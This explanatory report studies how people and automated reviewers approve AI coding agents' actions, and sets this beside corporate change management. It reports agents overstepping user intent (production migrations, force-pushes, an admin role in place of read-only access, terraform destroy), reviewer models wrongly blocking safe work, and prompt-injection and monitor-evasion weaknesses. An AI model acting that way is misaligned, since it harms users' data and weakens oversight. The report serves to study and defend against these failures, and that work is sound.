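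The rarer harmful requests are, the more harmless actions the fuller displays block for each extra harmful one they stop. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and reviewers behave as they did in the study. Compared with the short description, the display that states the consequence would stop about 31 more harmful actions and block almost 600 more harmless ones. At 17 extra seconds per request, reviewers would also spend about 47 more hours. That may be worthwhile for changes to a production database but not for edits to a text file.

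Hossain and colleagues' displays showed what the agent had done earlier and what the user had forbidden, but not the state of the system that the action would change, so the study did not test previews like Terraform's. They also did not preregister their analysis. People who expect half of all requests to be harmful may read more closely than a developer who has seen no harmful requests all week.

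### An experiment that would settle the question

A direct test of Wu and colleagues' hypothesis would use actions that are harmless in one system state and harmful in another. The same request would then appear in both states:

- `git reset --hard`, with either a clean folder or a day's uncommitted work
- `prisma migrate reset --force`, with a settings file that points to either a practice database or production
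- `DELETE FROM customers WHERE verified = false`, which matches either 40 test accounts or 4,000 real customers

The researchers would randomly assign developers to see the request alone or with a preview, such as the list of uncommitted files, the address of the database or the number of matching rows. A third group would see extra text as long as the preview but without any facts about the system's state, to check whether a longer request just makes people slow down. Each session would contain many routine requests and one harmful one, placed at random early or late, to also test whether previews still help a tired reviewer.

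The main score would be

difference = share of harmful actions refused − share of harmless actions refused

For developers who see only the request, this difference should be zero apart from chance, as long as they do not already know the state from their own work. Any reliable difference in the preview group would therefore come from the preview. Suppose developers without previews refuse 14% of the actions in either state. The preview group could then produce results such as these:

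| Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 14% | 0 | Previews do not change decisions, even if confidence rises |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | Previews make people more cautious but no more accurate |
| 60% | 8% | 52 points | Previews improve decisions |

If developers simply refused more actions of every kind, a study that scored only harmful actions would count that as a success. Developers should also rate their confidence in each answer, so that the researchers can see whether confidence rises more for right answers than for wrong ones.

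The experiment would need more people than the 20 per display in Hossain and colleagues' study. If each developer saw one harmful request, the experiment would need about 240 developers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 14% to 24%, and about 30 per group to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 45%.

Some of the previews should be wrong or incomplete, as real ones sometimes are. Hossain and colleagues recommend a similar test for their statements of consequences. In the customer example, the preview might still show 40 rows after an import has raised the number to 4,000. If developers who see this outdated preview approve the deletion more often than those who see no preview, it has made their approvals less safe, and the average benefit of previews will depend on how often they are accurate.

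## Automated reviewers that judge likely impact

An automated reviewer answers an agent's approval requests in place of a person. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the reviewer blocked 89% of the planted commands, and its block rate was the same early and late in a session. But the danger was clear from the commands themselves. When an action's effect depends on system state, the reviewer also needs facts about the system, and vendors deliberately withhold many of these.

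### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode uses a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action. Before building it, Anthropic had logged cases of its agents deleting branches of code on a shared server and attempting migrations on a production database. The agents were trying to help but went further than the user intended, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour. The classifier should also catch honest mistakes about how much an action will affect, such as when an agent treats a shared resource as a test copy.

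In the version Anthropic described in March 2026, an action went through up to five steps.

1. Fixed rules allow actions that change nothing, such as reading and searching files, and commands that the user has permitted in advance. Auto mode sets aside rules so broad that they would permit any script.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the developer can review them later through version control.
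3. Everything else, including shell commands, goes to a fast filter. The classifier answers only "yes" or "no" to blocking, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter blocks the action, the same model examines the same material again and reasons before answering.
5. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

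The reasoning stage makes auto mode much less disruptive. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But the reasoning stage also let through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught, which raised the miss rate on 52 real overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview for one type of subscription. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions on every plan start in auto mode unless the user's settings specify otherwise, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

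### OpenAI's Auto-review

When OpenAI's agent Codex asks to go beyond its sandbox, a reviewer called Auto-review considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the main agent is trained to finish the task, so it may treat needing approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer's only job is to decide whether the action should run.

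They illustrate the result with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
- 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied 7.
- After four of the denials, Codex continued in a safer way. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

The users answered three requests instead of the 720 that manual approval would have required. This is a large gain in convenience, but the snapshot does not show whether the 713 approvals were right or how many harmful actions ran inside the sandbox. An agent can do damage without leaving its permitted folder, for example by deleting the only copy of someone's work. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of the harmful actions in its tests would never have reached the reviewer under Auto-review's default configuration.

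Auto mode also leaves some actions unreviewed. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 253 actions in which Claude Code changed a system's state. Of these, 36.8% were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without consulting the classifier.

### Why the published results are not comparable

The share of dangerous actions that a reviewer blocks depends heavily on which actions the testers chose.

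| Dangerous actions tested | Reviewer | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1,053 commands planted in test sessions | Auto mode, August 2026 | 89% |
| 52 overeager actions from real sessions | Auto mode, March 2026 | 83% |
| Invented cases of overeager behaviour | Auto-review, April 2026 | 90.3% |
| Invented attacks inserted into real coding sessions | Auto mode, before and after improvements | 88%, then 93% |
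| Unsafe actions in tasks with ambiguous instructions | Auto mode, spring 2026 | 19% |

OpenAI invented its cases because its own traffic contains too few dangerous actions. Anthropic took its 52 real actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so they were probably harder to judge than the planted commands. The 89% and 83% figures therefore do not show that auto mode improved between March and August. The March test also had only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could have been anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

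The 19% comes from Ji and colleagues, who wrote 128 requests for system administration work. Each request made the user's goal clear but left the target, the blast radius or the level of risk unspecified. The file edits that skipped the classifier explain part of the poor result. Even among the 160 actions it did judge, the classifier blocked 29.7% of the unsafe ones and 31.9% of the safe ones, so its decisions did not separate the two groups. Ji and colleagues stress that their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because the workload was different. They also tested an early version of the classifier.

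Anthropic also measured harm in real use, not just blocked commands. From May to June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions.

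This comparison uses real work, but users chose their own mode, and people who approve manually may do riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions. About six of the flagged manual sessions and seven of the flagged auto mode sessions would then be seriously harmful, even though auto mode has the lower percentage.

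Comparing the same agent with and without its reviewer is more informative. Trajectory Labs did this for Anthropic in July 2026, using prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a web page or file to try to take control of an agent. Without a reviewer, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with an average of 0.09% against Claude models. Auto-review cut the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol to 5.83%, a reduction of more than two thirds. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but almost none had succeeded without it. The gap between the vendors therefore came mostly from the agents. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

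### Hidden outputs and selected facts

The first auto mode classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but neither the agent's explanations nor the tools' results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the results because planted text usually arrives in them. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

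Hiding the results protects the classifier, but it also hides system state. If an agent ran `git status` and then `git reset --hard`, the March classifier received both commands but not the list of uncommitted files, so it could judge the effect no better than a person who reads only the request. In Alexey Grigorev's case, it would have received `terraform plan` and `terraform apply` but not the hundred resources in the plan.

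Anthropic accepted this drawback at first. In its example, an agent cancels "job abc123" when the user never mentioned that ID. The classifier cannot determine whether the agent found the ID in a query result or made it up.

Later versions give the classifier selected facts but still hide most output from it. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code now runs `git status` itself before a command that would discard uncommitted work, then passes the classifier whether there are staged, modified or untracked files. This leaves little room for planted text because the agent did not write the check and the result covers only the state of the files.

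For other facts, the classifier relies on defaults or names.

| Fact | What the classifier has to go on | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommitted work | The result of a `git status` check | Whether anyone still needs the work |
| Whether a repository is public | The host, the name or a message from the user; otherwise it assumes the repository is private | A public repository with no such sign |
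| Whether a machine is production | "prod" or "production" in its name, or a list written by the company | A production machine with another name that is not on the list |
| Which folder a deletion will hit | The path in the command; it blocks some forced deletions if the path came only from hidden output | What the folder contains |

The row on repositories shows how much a product announcement can simplify. In August, Anthropic wrote that the classifier checks whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted. Its detailed documentation adds that the classifier does not receive the output of a command that looks up the repository's visibility. If the user knows that a repository is public, saying so in a message is more dependable than relying on that command.

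The last row matters for the Windows deletion described earlier. A full path in the classifier's input would have identified the folder the script was about to empty, but would not have shown that the folder contained 614 junctions leading into the live project.

Some evidence suggests that more context helps. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by adding information about repository visibility, the state of Git and rules for handling data. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had no access to, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic changed facts and rules together, so the test does not show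 how much of the improvement came from the facts.

Anthropic lets companies attach a note to a tool's result, and the classifier receives the note but not the result. For example, a script could count the deletions in a Terraform plan and pass on only the number. This would be useful because auto mode's default rules block plans that destroy resources, but the classifier doesn't normally receive command output, including the plan.

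### Whether consent covers the effect

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes). The agent then force-pushes, replacing the code's history on the server, which the user did not ask for. In other cases, the classifier treated one earlier approval as permission for a similar action. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

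Consent is difficult to judge partly because it concerns effects. Let *C* be the set of effects the user has agreed to. The reviewer has to decide whether

F(action, state) belongs to *C*

This can go wrong in two ways. The reviewer may misread *C*, as with the pull request, or it may lack the facts needed to work out *F*. Suppose a user asks an agent to "delete the old branches", and the agent proposes deleting every branch whose name starts with `test`. This is probably what she meant if the pattern matches only three of her own branches, but not if it also matches forty that belong to colleagues. Even a reviewer that understands her perfectly needs the list of matching branches to tell which is the case.

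Sometimes the command's text is enough to show that an action goes beyond what the user asked for. Someone at Anthropic asked an agent for read-only access to billing information, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control over the account. Auto mode blocked the action.

The current rules distinguish general from specific requests. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. A specific request overrides most of the default blocks, but not the rule against sending private data to outsiders.

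A specific request is good evidence that the user wants the command run, but weaker evidence that they want its effect. The default rules now block `terraform destroy`, and Grigorev's silence after the agent proposed it would not count as a specific request. But if he had typed "yes, run terraform destroy", the classifier could have allowed it. He would still have believed that the command removed only duplicates, and the classifier would have had no access to the state file that showed otherwise.

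### Showing the reviewer what the command did

Wu, Chen and colleagues built a reviewer, Caper, that judges observed effects. They illustrate the need for it with the command `make clean && make`, which developers use to delete old build files and rebuild a program. What `clean` deletes depends on a file called the Makefile. In one project it removes only the build folder, but in another it removes the source code and the Git history.

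Caper handles each shell command in four steps.

1. It saves a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, and records changed files, attempted connections and reads of passwords or other secrets. The agent does not receive the output yet.
3. It condenses the record into a report of at most 8 kilobytes, which a separate model compares with the user's task.
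4. If that model approves, the container keeps the changes and the agent receives the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

The researchers tested this on 102 tasks in which a requested tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. They paired each task with a harmless version that had the same request and command, so only the tool's code differed. They also varied what the reviewing model received.

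| Information given to the reviewer | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without any reviewer, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. A reviewer that received only the conversation and command reduced this a lot, but it also blocked most of the harmless twins. Giving the reviewer predictions reduced harm further but did not help it recognise the harmless twins. Harm and the blocking of harmless twins were both low only when the reviewer received observed effects.

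With auto mode's design, harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks in this test. When the researchers replaced its classifier with Caper inside Claude Code, the figure fell to 6.9%. They ran both with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewing model, so the 62.7% is a result for auto mode's design, not for the classifier Anthropic supplies. The tasks also hid the harm inside tools, which favours a reviewer that observes effects. On 682 more varied tasks, harm occurred in 14.8% with auto mode and 10.0% with Caper in Claude Code.

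In one task, the agent had to run a database migration with `make migrate`, which also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command. Caper's report showed the database file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewer blocked the command because the shrinkage suggested data loss without a backup. The agent then copied the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

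A reviewer still needs good judgement when it can see an action's observed effects. With a weaker model as the reviewer, the effects report cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The weaker model approved more tasks overall, both harmless and harmful, including tasks whose reports showed the damage.

Caper adds about half a second per approved command and costs $0.019 per task, compared with $0.017 for the same reviewer without the report. Its main limitation is that it can undo only changes inside the container. It cannot take back an email or restore a database hosted elsewhere, so it switches off the network. A migration of a remote production database would therefore fail in Caper's container, and engineers would still have to rehearse it on a clone. The tests did not include an attacker who had adapted to Caper.

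### When the reviewer stops safe work

A reviewer that blocks everything would prevent all harm, so tests also have to count needless blocks. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) contains 106 short descriptions of an agent about to act at work. Each includes the user's request, the proposed action and the available evidence. The correct answer is "proceed" in 56 cases and "hold" in 50. Serdar and Mertayak tested 30 combinations of models and reasoning settings, five times on each case.

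Judged by the majority of the five answers, the models wrongly held 28.1% of the safe actions and wrongly allowed 1.0% of the unsafe ones. The low rate of wrongly allowed actions contrasts with the results of Ji and colleagues, but SteerBench-Work gives the model the relevant evidence in writing. For example, all 30 combinations held the action in a case where an agent was about to send debt notices to 12,400 people and the evidence included a legal review that found the calculation unlawful.

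That case resembles a well-known scandal over automated debt notices in Australia. Its mirror case looks similar but reverses the evidence. The agent is about to send a single notice, and signed checks confirm the legal basis, the facts and a fair procedure. Of the 30 combinations, 24 still held the notice. Across all such pairs and similar cases, the models were correct 98.5% of the time when the case followed a real incident and 63.8% of the time when the evidence was reversed. This suggests that giving a model a reassuring fact is not always enough, because it may react to the familiar danger instead.

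The size of this effect is uncertain. Three people labelled the cases independently, and the gap between incidents and mirrors shrank to about 4 points when their majority answers were used as the key. The two error rates remained far apart, at 41.1% and 0.36%. The safe cases may have been harder, since many contain an apparent danger that the evidence rules out. They are also far from typical, which helps explain why Anthropic measured a false-block rate of only 0.4% on its employees' ordinary tool calls.

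More reasoning did not reliably help. With high reasoning effort, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrongly held 30.4% of the safe actions, up from 14.3% with minimal effort. For GPT-5.4 nano, high effort reduced that share from 80.4% to 44.6%.

SteerBench-Work describes a single decision without carrying it out. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measures how a reviewer's intervention affects the rest of the task. In its simulated online shop, agents issue refunds, cancel orders, send emails and correct stock levels. Before each irreversible action, a supervising model receives the run so far and either lets the agent proceed or substitutes one action of its own. It can intervene only once per run and is not told whether the run will fail.

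After an intervention, the researchers restore the shop's exact state, carry out the substitute action and let the agent finish the task five times. They also replay the agent's original action five times, because an agent sometimes recovers without help. The supervisor's score is

net score = success rate with the intervention − success rate without it − 5 points

The 5 points are an assumed penalty for interrupting the agent. A run without an intervention scores 0. The test used 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success.

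| Supervisor | Failing runs interrupted | Average gain on failing runs | Good runs interrupted | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 points | 2 of 25 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 points | 3 of 25 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 points | 1 of 25 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 points | 8 of 25 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 points | 3 of 25 | 18.1 |

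All five supervisors intervened in almost every failing run, but their interventions raised the success rate by less than half. Choosing a useful correction was harder than intervening in the right runs. GPT-6.1 Sol was the clearest example. When the researchers told it that a run had failed and let it correct any step, it raised the success rate on the same runs by 45.2 points. During live runs, it mostly made the agent read another document or order, and the agent could then repeat its mistake. A company that picks a reviewer because it explains past accidents well may therefore not get the best one for preventing new accidents.

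Needless interruptions did little harm here because over two thirds of the runs were heading for failure. If only 1% were, the same rates would give Claude Haiku 5.5 a net score of about 0.1 and GPT-6 Luna about −0.5, so GPT-6 Luna's interruptions would do more harm than good. These figures are rough because they rest on 25 good runs and an assumed penalty for interrupting. In auto mode, a needless block usually leads to a single retry, but a block that ends in a request to the user can delay the work for hours.

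### What the vendors still leave to people

OpenAI and Anthropic both warn against relying on these reviewers alone. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review does not guarantee security, and that their own testers found it approved some commands it should have stopped. Auto-review is also not designed to catch an agent that hides its intentions, since such an agent could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where nothing is reviewed.

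Anthropic considers auto mode, with its 17% miss rate, a substantial improvement for a developer who had switched off all prompts, but arguably a step backwards for one who carefully reviewed every action. In August, after the much better result on planted commands, Anthropic still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

This advice works only if the person reviews carefully, which few of the testers did after dozens of prompts. Auto mode can help by reducing the number of prompts. Anthropic lets users write rules that always send chosen commands to a person, even in auto mode. A team could write such rules for `terraform apply` and for migrations, and let the classifier handle the rest. The person would then answer a few requests a day instead of hundreds, and would have time to read the plan, which the classifier never receives.

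## How organisations approve changes to running systems

A developer who approves a migration in Claude Code may still need her company's permission to run it. Most large organisations control changes to production through change management, a set of rules about who examines a change, what they need to know and who may approve it. The central document is the request for change. For the migration that deletes the phone number column from an online shop's customer table, it might read:

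```
Change:         delete the column "phone" from the customer table
Reason:         drivers now contact customers through the app
Risk:           medium; the delivery software reads this column
Test evidence:  ran on staging on Tuesday without errors
Back-out plan:  copy the column first, restore it from the copy
When:           Sunday, 02:00
```

An agent's approval request typically contains only the first line of a change request, written as a command. In the other fields, the author explains why the team wants the change, what could go wrong and how the team would restore the earlier state. But she can include only what she knows, and this change request leaves out the program that texts customers because nobody recorded its nightly export.

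### Types of change and the advisory board

Organisations sort changes into types so that routine work does not wait for a full review. Many use terms from the Information Technology Infrastructure Library (ITIL), a collection of advice on running computer services.

| Type | Example | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Renewing a website's security certificate | Nobody each time, because the organisation has approved the procedure in advance |
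| Normal | Deleting the phone number column | A reviewer or manager, and usually a board if the risk is high |
| Emergency | Undoing a faulty release during an outage | A few people with the authority to decide quickly |

The change-advisory board is a group of technical experts, managers and business representatives that meets regularly to assess, prioritise and schedule changes. Many organisations call the high-risk changes that go to the board "major". According to O'Reilly's *Change control in DevOps*, ITIL's paperwork and meetings were designed for big, infrequent changes.

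### The duty to analyse impact

Some organisations have to examine a change's effects before they approve it. US federal agencies use SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its control on changes, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, requires an organisation to decide which types of change it will control, review each proposed change of those types, and explicitly consider the change's impact on security and privacy when approving or rejecting it. The organisation also has to document its decisions and keep records of the changes.

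The next control, CM-4, requires organisations to analyse the impact of a change before anyone makes it. Open Security Architecture's *CM-04 Impact Analyses* adds NIST's guidance that the analysts need technical expertise and that the analysis includes reading the system's design documents and operating procedures.

Together, the two controls make approvers consider the effect of a change when deciding whether to allow it. Security here includes keeping data intact and available, so an analysis of the phone number migration should cover the loss of the numbers as well as any leak. But design documents can be out of date, and an analyst who relies on them to learn how the system is supposed to work would probably miss the unrecorded export.

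### How often boards say no

*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a report by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), uses data from 23 banks, insurers and other financial firms on the changes they made to production systems in 2019. Four more firms supplied their full logs of changes and incidents.

| Changes in 2019 | Number | Share that led to an incident |
|---|---|---|
| All | Over 1 million | 1.6% |
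| Major | Nearly 68,000 | 3.8% |
| Emergency | Over 33,000 | 1.5% |

Advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. The FCA questions whether such boards provide much assurance, and suggests that many of them coordinate changes more than they inspect them.

A high approval rate is weak evidence by itself of whether review works, as it was for Claude Code's permission prompts. Suppose a board reviews 1,000 major changes and rejects 100. Of the 900 it approves, 3.8% cause incidents, which is about 34. If all the rejected changes would have caused incidents, the board prevented 100. If they were no riskier than the approved changes, it prevented about four. The FCA's figures fit both cases. Teams may also improve or withdraw weak proposals because they expect the board to question them.

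Firms call a change major because they consider it risky, so the higher failure rate of major changes doesn't show that boards do harm. Participants in the FCA's workshops blamed the failures on how complex these changes are and how hard they are to split up.

The low rate for emergency changes is more surprising, because they receive a quicker review. The FCA suggests that staff may be more careful in an emergency. It also notes that an incident is often already open when staff make the change, so they may not record further problems as a new incident.

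### External approval and failure rates

DORA, a research programme now part of Google, surveys software professionals about how their organisations work and perform. *Streamlining change approval* summarises DORA's 2019 findings. Approval by a board or a senior manager outside the team was associated with worse delivery performance, and DORA found no evidence that more formal external review was associated with fewer failed changes.

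An earlier analysis of the 2014 to 2017 surveys, quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, similarly found that organisations with external approval delivered changes more slowly, released less often and took longer to recover from failures. External approval was not correlated with their failure rates. In separate research, Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that sending every change to a board was not correlated with better availability or a lower failure rate.

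According to DORA, slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which are more likely to fail. The FCA's data partly support this, because firms with smaller, more frequent releases had more success. But the FCA also found that firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old had fewer incidents from changes. Its evidence therefore supports small releases but doesn't support abandoning formal control.

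These are all correlations, and the cause could run the other way. A company that has just had several outages may set up a board, so boards and failures would appear together even if boards help. DORA warns against responding to outages with more approvals, which suggests that companies often do. Companies with old systems may also tend to have both more boards and more failures. The FCA found more failed changes at firms with more outdated technology.

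A failure rate also counts a slow website and the loss of every customer's data as one failure each. If a board prevents one disaster in every 10,000 changes, the rate falls by only 0.01 percentage points, too little for any survey to detect.

The findings are still good evidence that outside approval does not usually reduce failures by a lot, because a large reduction should have shown up somewhere. They do not show that a particular company could safely abolish its board. To find out, the company could randomly assign comparable changes to either the board or a colleague on the same team for approval, then compare the number and severity of incidents.

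### What boards are good for

A board brings together people who know different parts of a system. In the phone number example, someone from customer service might ask what will happen to the text messages, revealing a dependency that no graph contains. The FCA found that firms with fewer failed changes drew on a wide range of technical and business knowledge. Firms agreed that a project's dependence on other projects was the most consistent sign of high risk.

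The board can also notice conflicts between changes that each look safe alone. For example, one team may plan to move the backup server on Saturday night, while another plans a migration whose back-out plan relies on that server.

Accountability is another reason to have a board. If the shop wants to release a new checkout page just before Christmas, somebody has to accept the risk on behalf of the business, and an engineer may not have the authority. DORA would keep the board for such decisions, and for coordinating teams and improving the process.

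Many regulations also require separation of duties, which means that nobody may approve a change they wrote. This makes fraud harder and gives a second person the chance to find mistakes. DORA argues that a colleague's review can meet the requirement if the team's development platform records the comments and approvals.

### Atlassian's deleted sites

On 5 April 2022 Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking program Jira, deleted 883 customer sites in 23 minutes. A site contains all of a customer's Atlassian products. The deletion affected 775 customers, some of whom waited up to 14 days to get their sites back. Atlassian (2022) explains in its review that it had meant to remove only an old app, Insight, from these sites.

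1. One team asked another to delete the app. It supplied the identifiers of whole sites instead of those of the app on each site.
2. Reviewers checked which interface the deletion script called and how it called it. They did not check what the identifiers referred to.
3. Engineers tested the script on staging. The identifiers did not exist there, so the test could not reveal the mistake.
4. They ran the script on 30 production sites, where it removed only the app. The list for this run dated from before the misunderstanding and contained the right identifiers.
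5. They ran it again with the new list. The interface accepted identifiers of either kind and deleted whatever they referred to, without a warning.

According to iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"*, Atlassian's technology chief named a second error. The engineers ran the script in the mode that deletes permanently, instead of the mode that marks something for deletion and allows recovery.

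A conventional request for this change could have looked reassuring. In the invented form below, the first five lines fit what the engineers believed at the time:

```
Change:         delete the old Insight app from customer sites
Reason:         Jira Service Management now includes its functions
Risk:           low; existing script and process
Test evidence:  passed on staging and on 30 production sites
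Back-out plan:  restore from backup
Objects found:  883 sites, 0 apps
```

The mistake is visible only in the last line. A program would have to fill in that line by looking up every identifier in production, because the team had confused the identifiers and would have written "883 apps". The test evidence is true but misleading, because the 30-site run used a different kind of identifier. The back-out plan also leaves out a problem. Atlassian had backups and could restore a single site, but had no established process for restoring hundreds at once.

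The interface could have prevented the deletion without a reviewer. If the script had to specify that it was deleting an app, the interface could have rejected a site's identifier. Atlassian blocked bulk deletions of sites after the incident and later reduced the number of services that can delete anything.

### AWS's approval tiers for agents

AWS now advises companies to sort agents' actions much as change managers sort changes. Its *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* describes three tiers, based on an action's impact and whether someone can reverse it.

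| Tier | Actions | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Low-risk and reversible | The agent proceeds |
| Notify | Medium-risk | The agent proceeds, and an operator is aware of it |
| Approve | High-risk or irreversible | The agent waits for a person |

For the third tier, AWS recommends giving the reviewer a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of the agent's actions. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* adds the data sources behind the agent's decision to this list, and warns that review becomes a formality if people see only the proposed action. If nobody answers in time, the request should go to another reviewer or the system should fall back to a safe default, usually blocking the action. The company should log who made the decision, what they decided and when.

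AWS's recommendations would make an agent's approval request much more like a request for change, but AWS does not explain how to produce the impact assessment, the hardest field to fill in. The agent's reasoning can also mislead the reviewer. Alexey Grigorev found his agent's argument for `terraform destroy` logical, and the command deleted his production database. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its automated reviewer so that they cannot mislead it.

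AWS wants fixed rules to determine an action's final tier, because planted text could mislead a language model. The rules can use the kind of action, the resource it affects, and signals such as the time of day and recent anomalies. A rule based on what a command normally does could still put `prisma migrate diff` in the autonomous tier.

A reviewer may also approve a pattern once, so that matching actions no longer need approval. This resembles a standard change. AWS advises companies to limit each such approval to a specific command, parameter pattern or resource, to be able to revoke it, and to avoid approving every action of a type. Many Claude Code users have rules for `python` commands that are nearly that broad.

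### Amazon's disputed review rules

Amazon, AWS's parent company, changed some of its review rules after outages that news reports linked to AI tools. The company disputes much of the reporting.

The first outage, in December 2025, interrupted AWS's cost-tracking service in one region. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, relays a Financial Times report that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make the changes. In a February 2026 statement, Amazon blamed user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access, and said the same could have happened with any tool. It also announced "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

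Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including one in which shoppers could not check out for about six hours. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* cited a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that an internal document originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but that the reference was removed before the meeting where staff discussed the outages. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. It also said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false.

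Amazon may nevertheless have tightened review in another way. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* summarises reports, based on internal documents, that engineers temporarily need additional approvals, more documentation and automated checks to change about 335 critical retail systems. These rules are compatible with Amazon's denial if they depend on which system an engineer changes, not on whether AI helped. The reports do not compare failure rates before and after the rules took effect, so they provide no evidence that the extra review works.

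In the one incident that did involve AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A senior reviewer would have caught the error only if she had known the wiki was wrong. A request that named the wiki page and the date of its last edit would have given any reviewer a reason to check. AWS's advice to show data sources would help here if the sources included dates.

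### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Apart from a rule for biometric identification, it does not require people to approve individual actions.

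These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for many systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act shortly before then. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a product. National Law Review lists employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone uses.

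An agent that migrates an online shop's database would probably not count as high-risk, but one that helps to run a power grid might. For a high-risk agent, an approval prompt showing only a command and its parameters would be a poor way to meet Article 14.

### When a hundred changes arrive each day

Large organisations already handle about a hundred changes a day. The firms in the FCA's review averaged 35,000 each in 2019, or about 96 a day. They could cope because they treated some changes differently from others, and only about 7% were major. At 15 minutes each, reviewing the seven major changes in a hundred would take less than two hours a day, while reviewing all hundred would take 25 hours. A board that met for two hours a week and considered every change would have about ten seconds for each.

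Sorting changes into types therefore carries over well to agents, but advance approval needs more care. An organisation approves a standard change because the procedure has worked before, but an agent may run it when the system is in a different state. Restarting one of a website's servers is routine while the others are healthy, but takes the site offline if it is the last one working. Limits on commands and parameters do not prevent this. A standing permission to empty a mirror folder would also have covered the Windows deletion.

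Each standard change for agents should therefore have conditions that software checks when the action runs, such as "at least two other servers are healthy" or "no links lead out of this folder". It also needs a limit on how many times it can be made in total, because an agent that may delete one customer record without approval could otherwise delete 10,000 one at a time.

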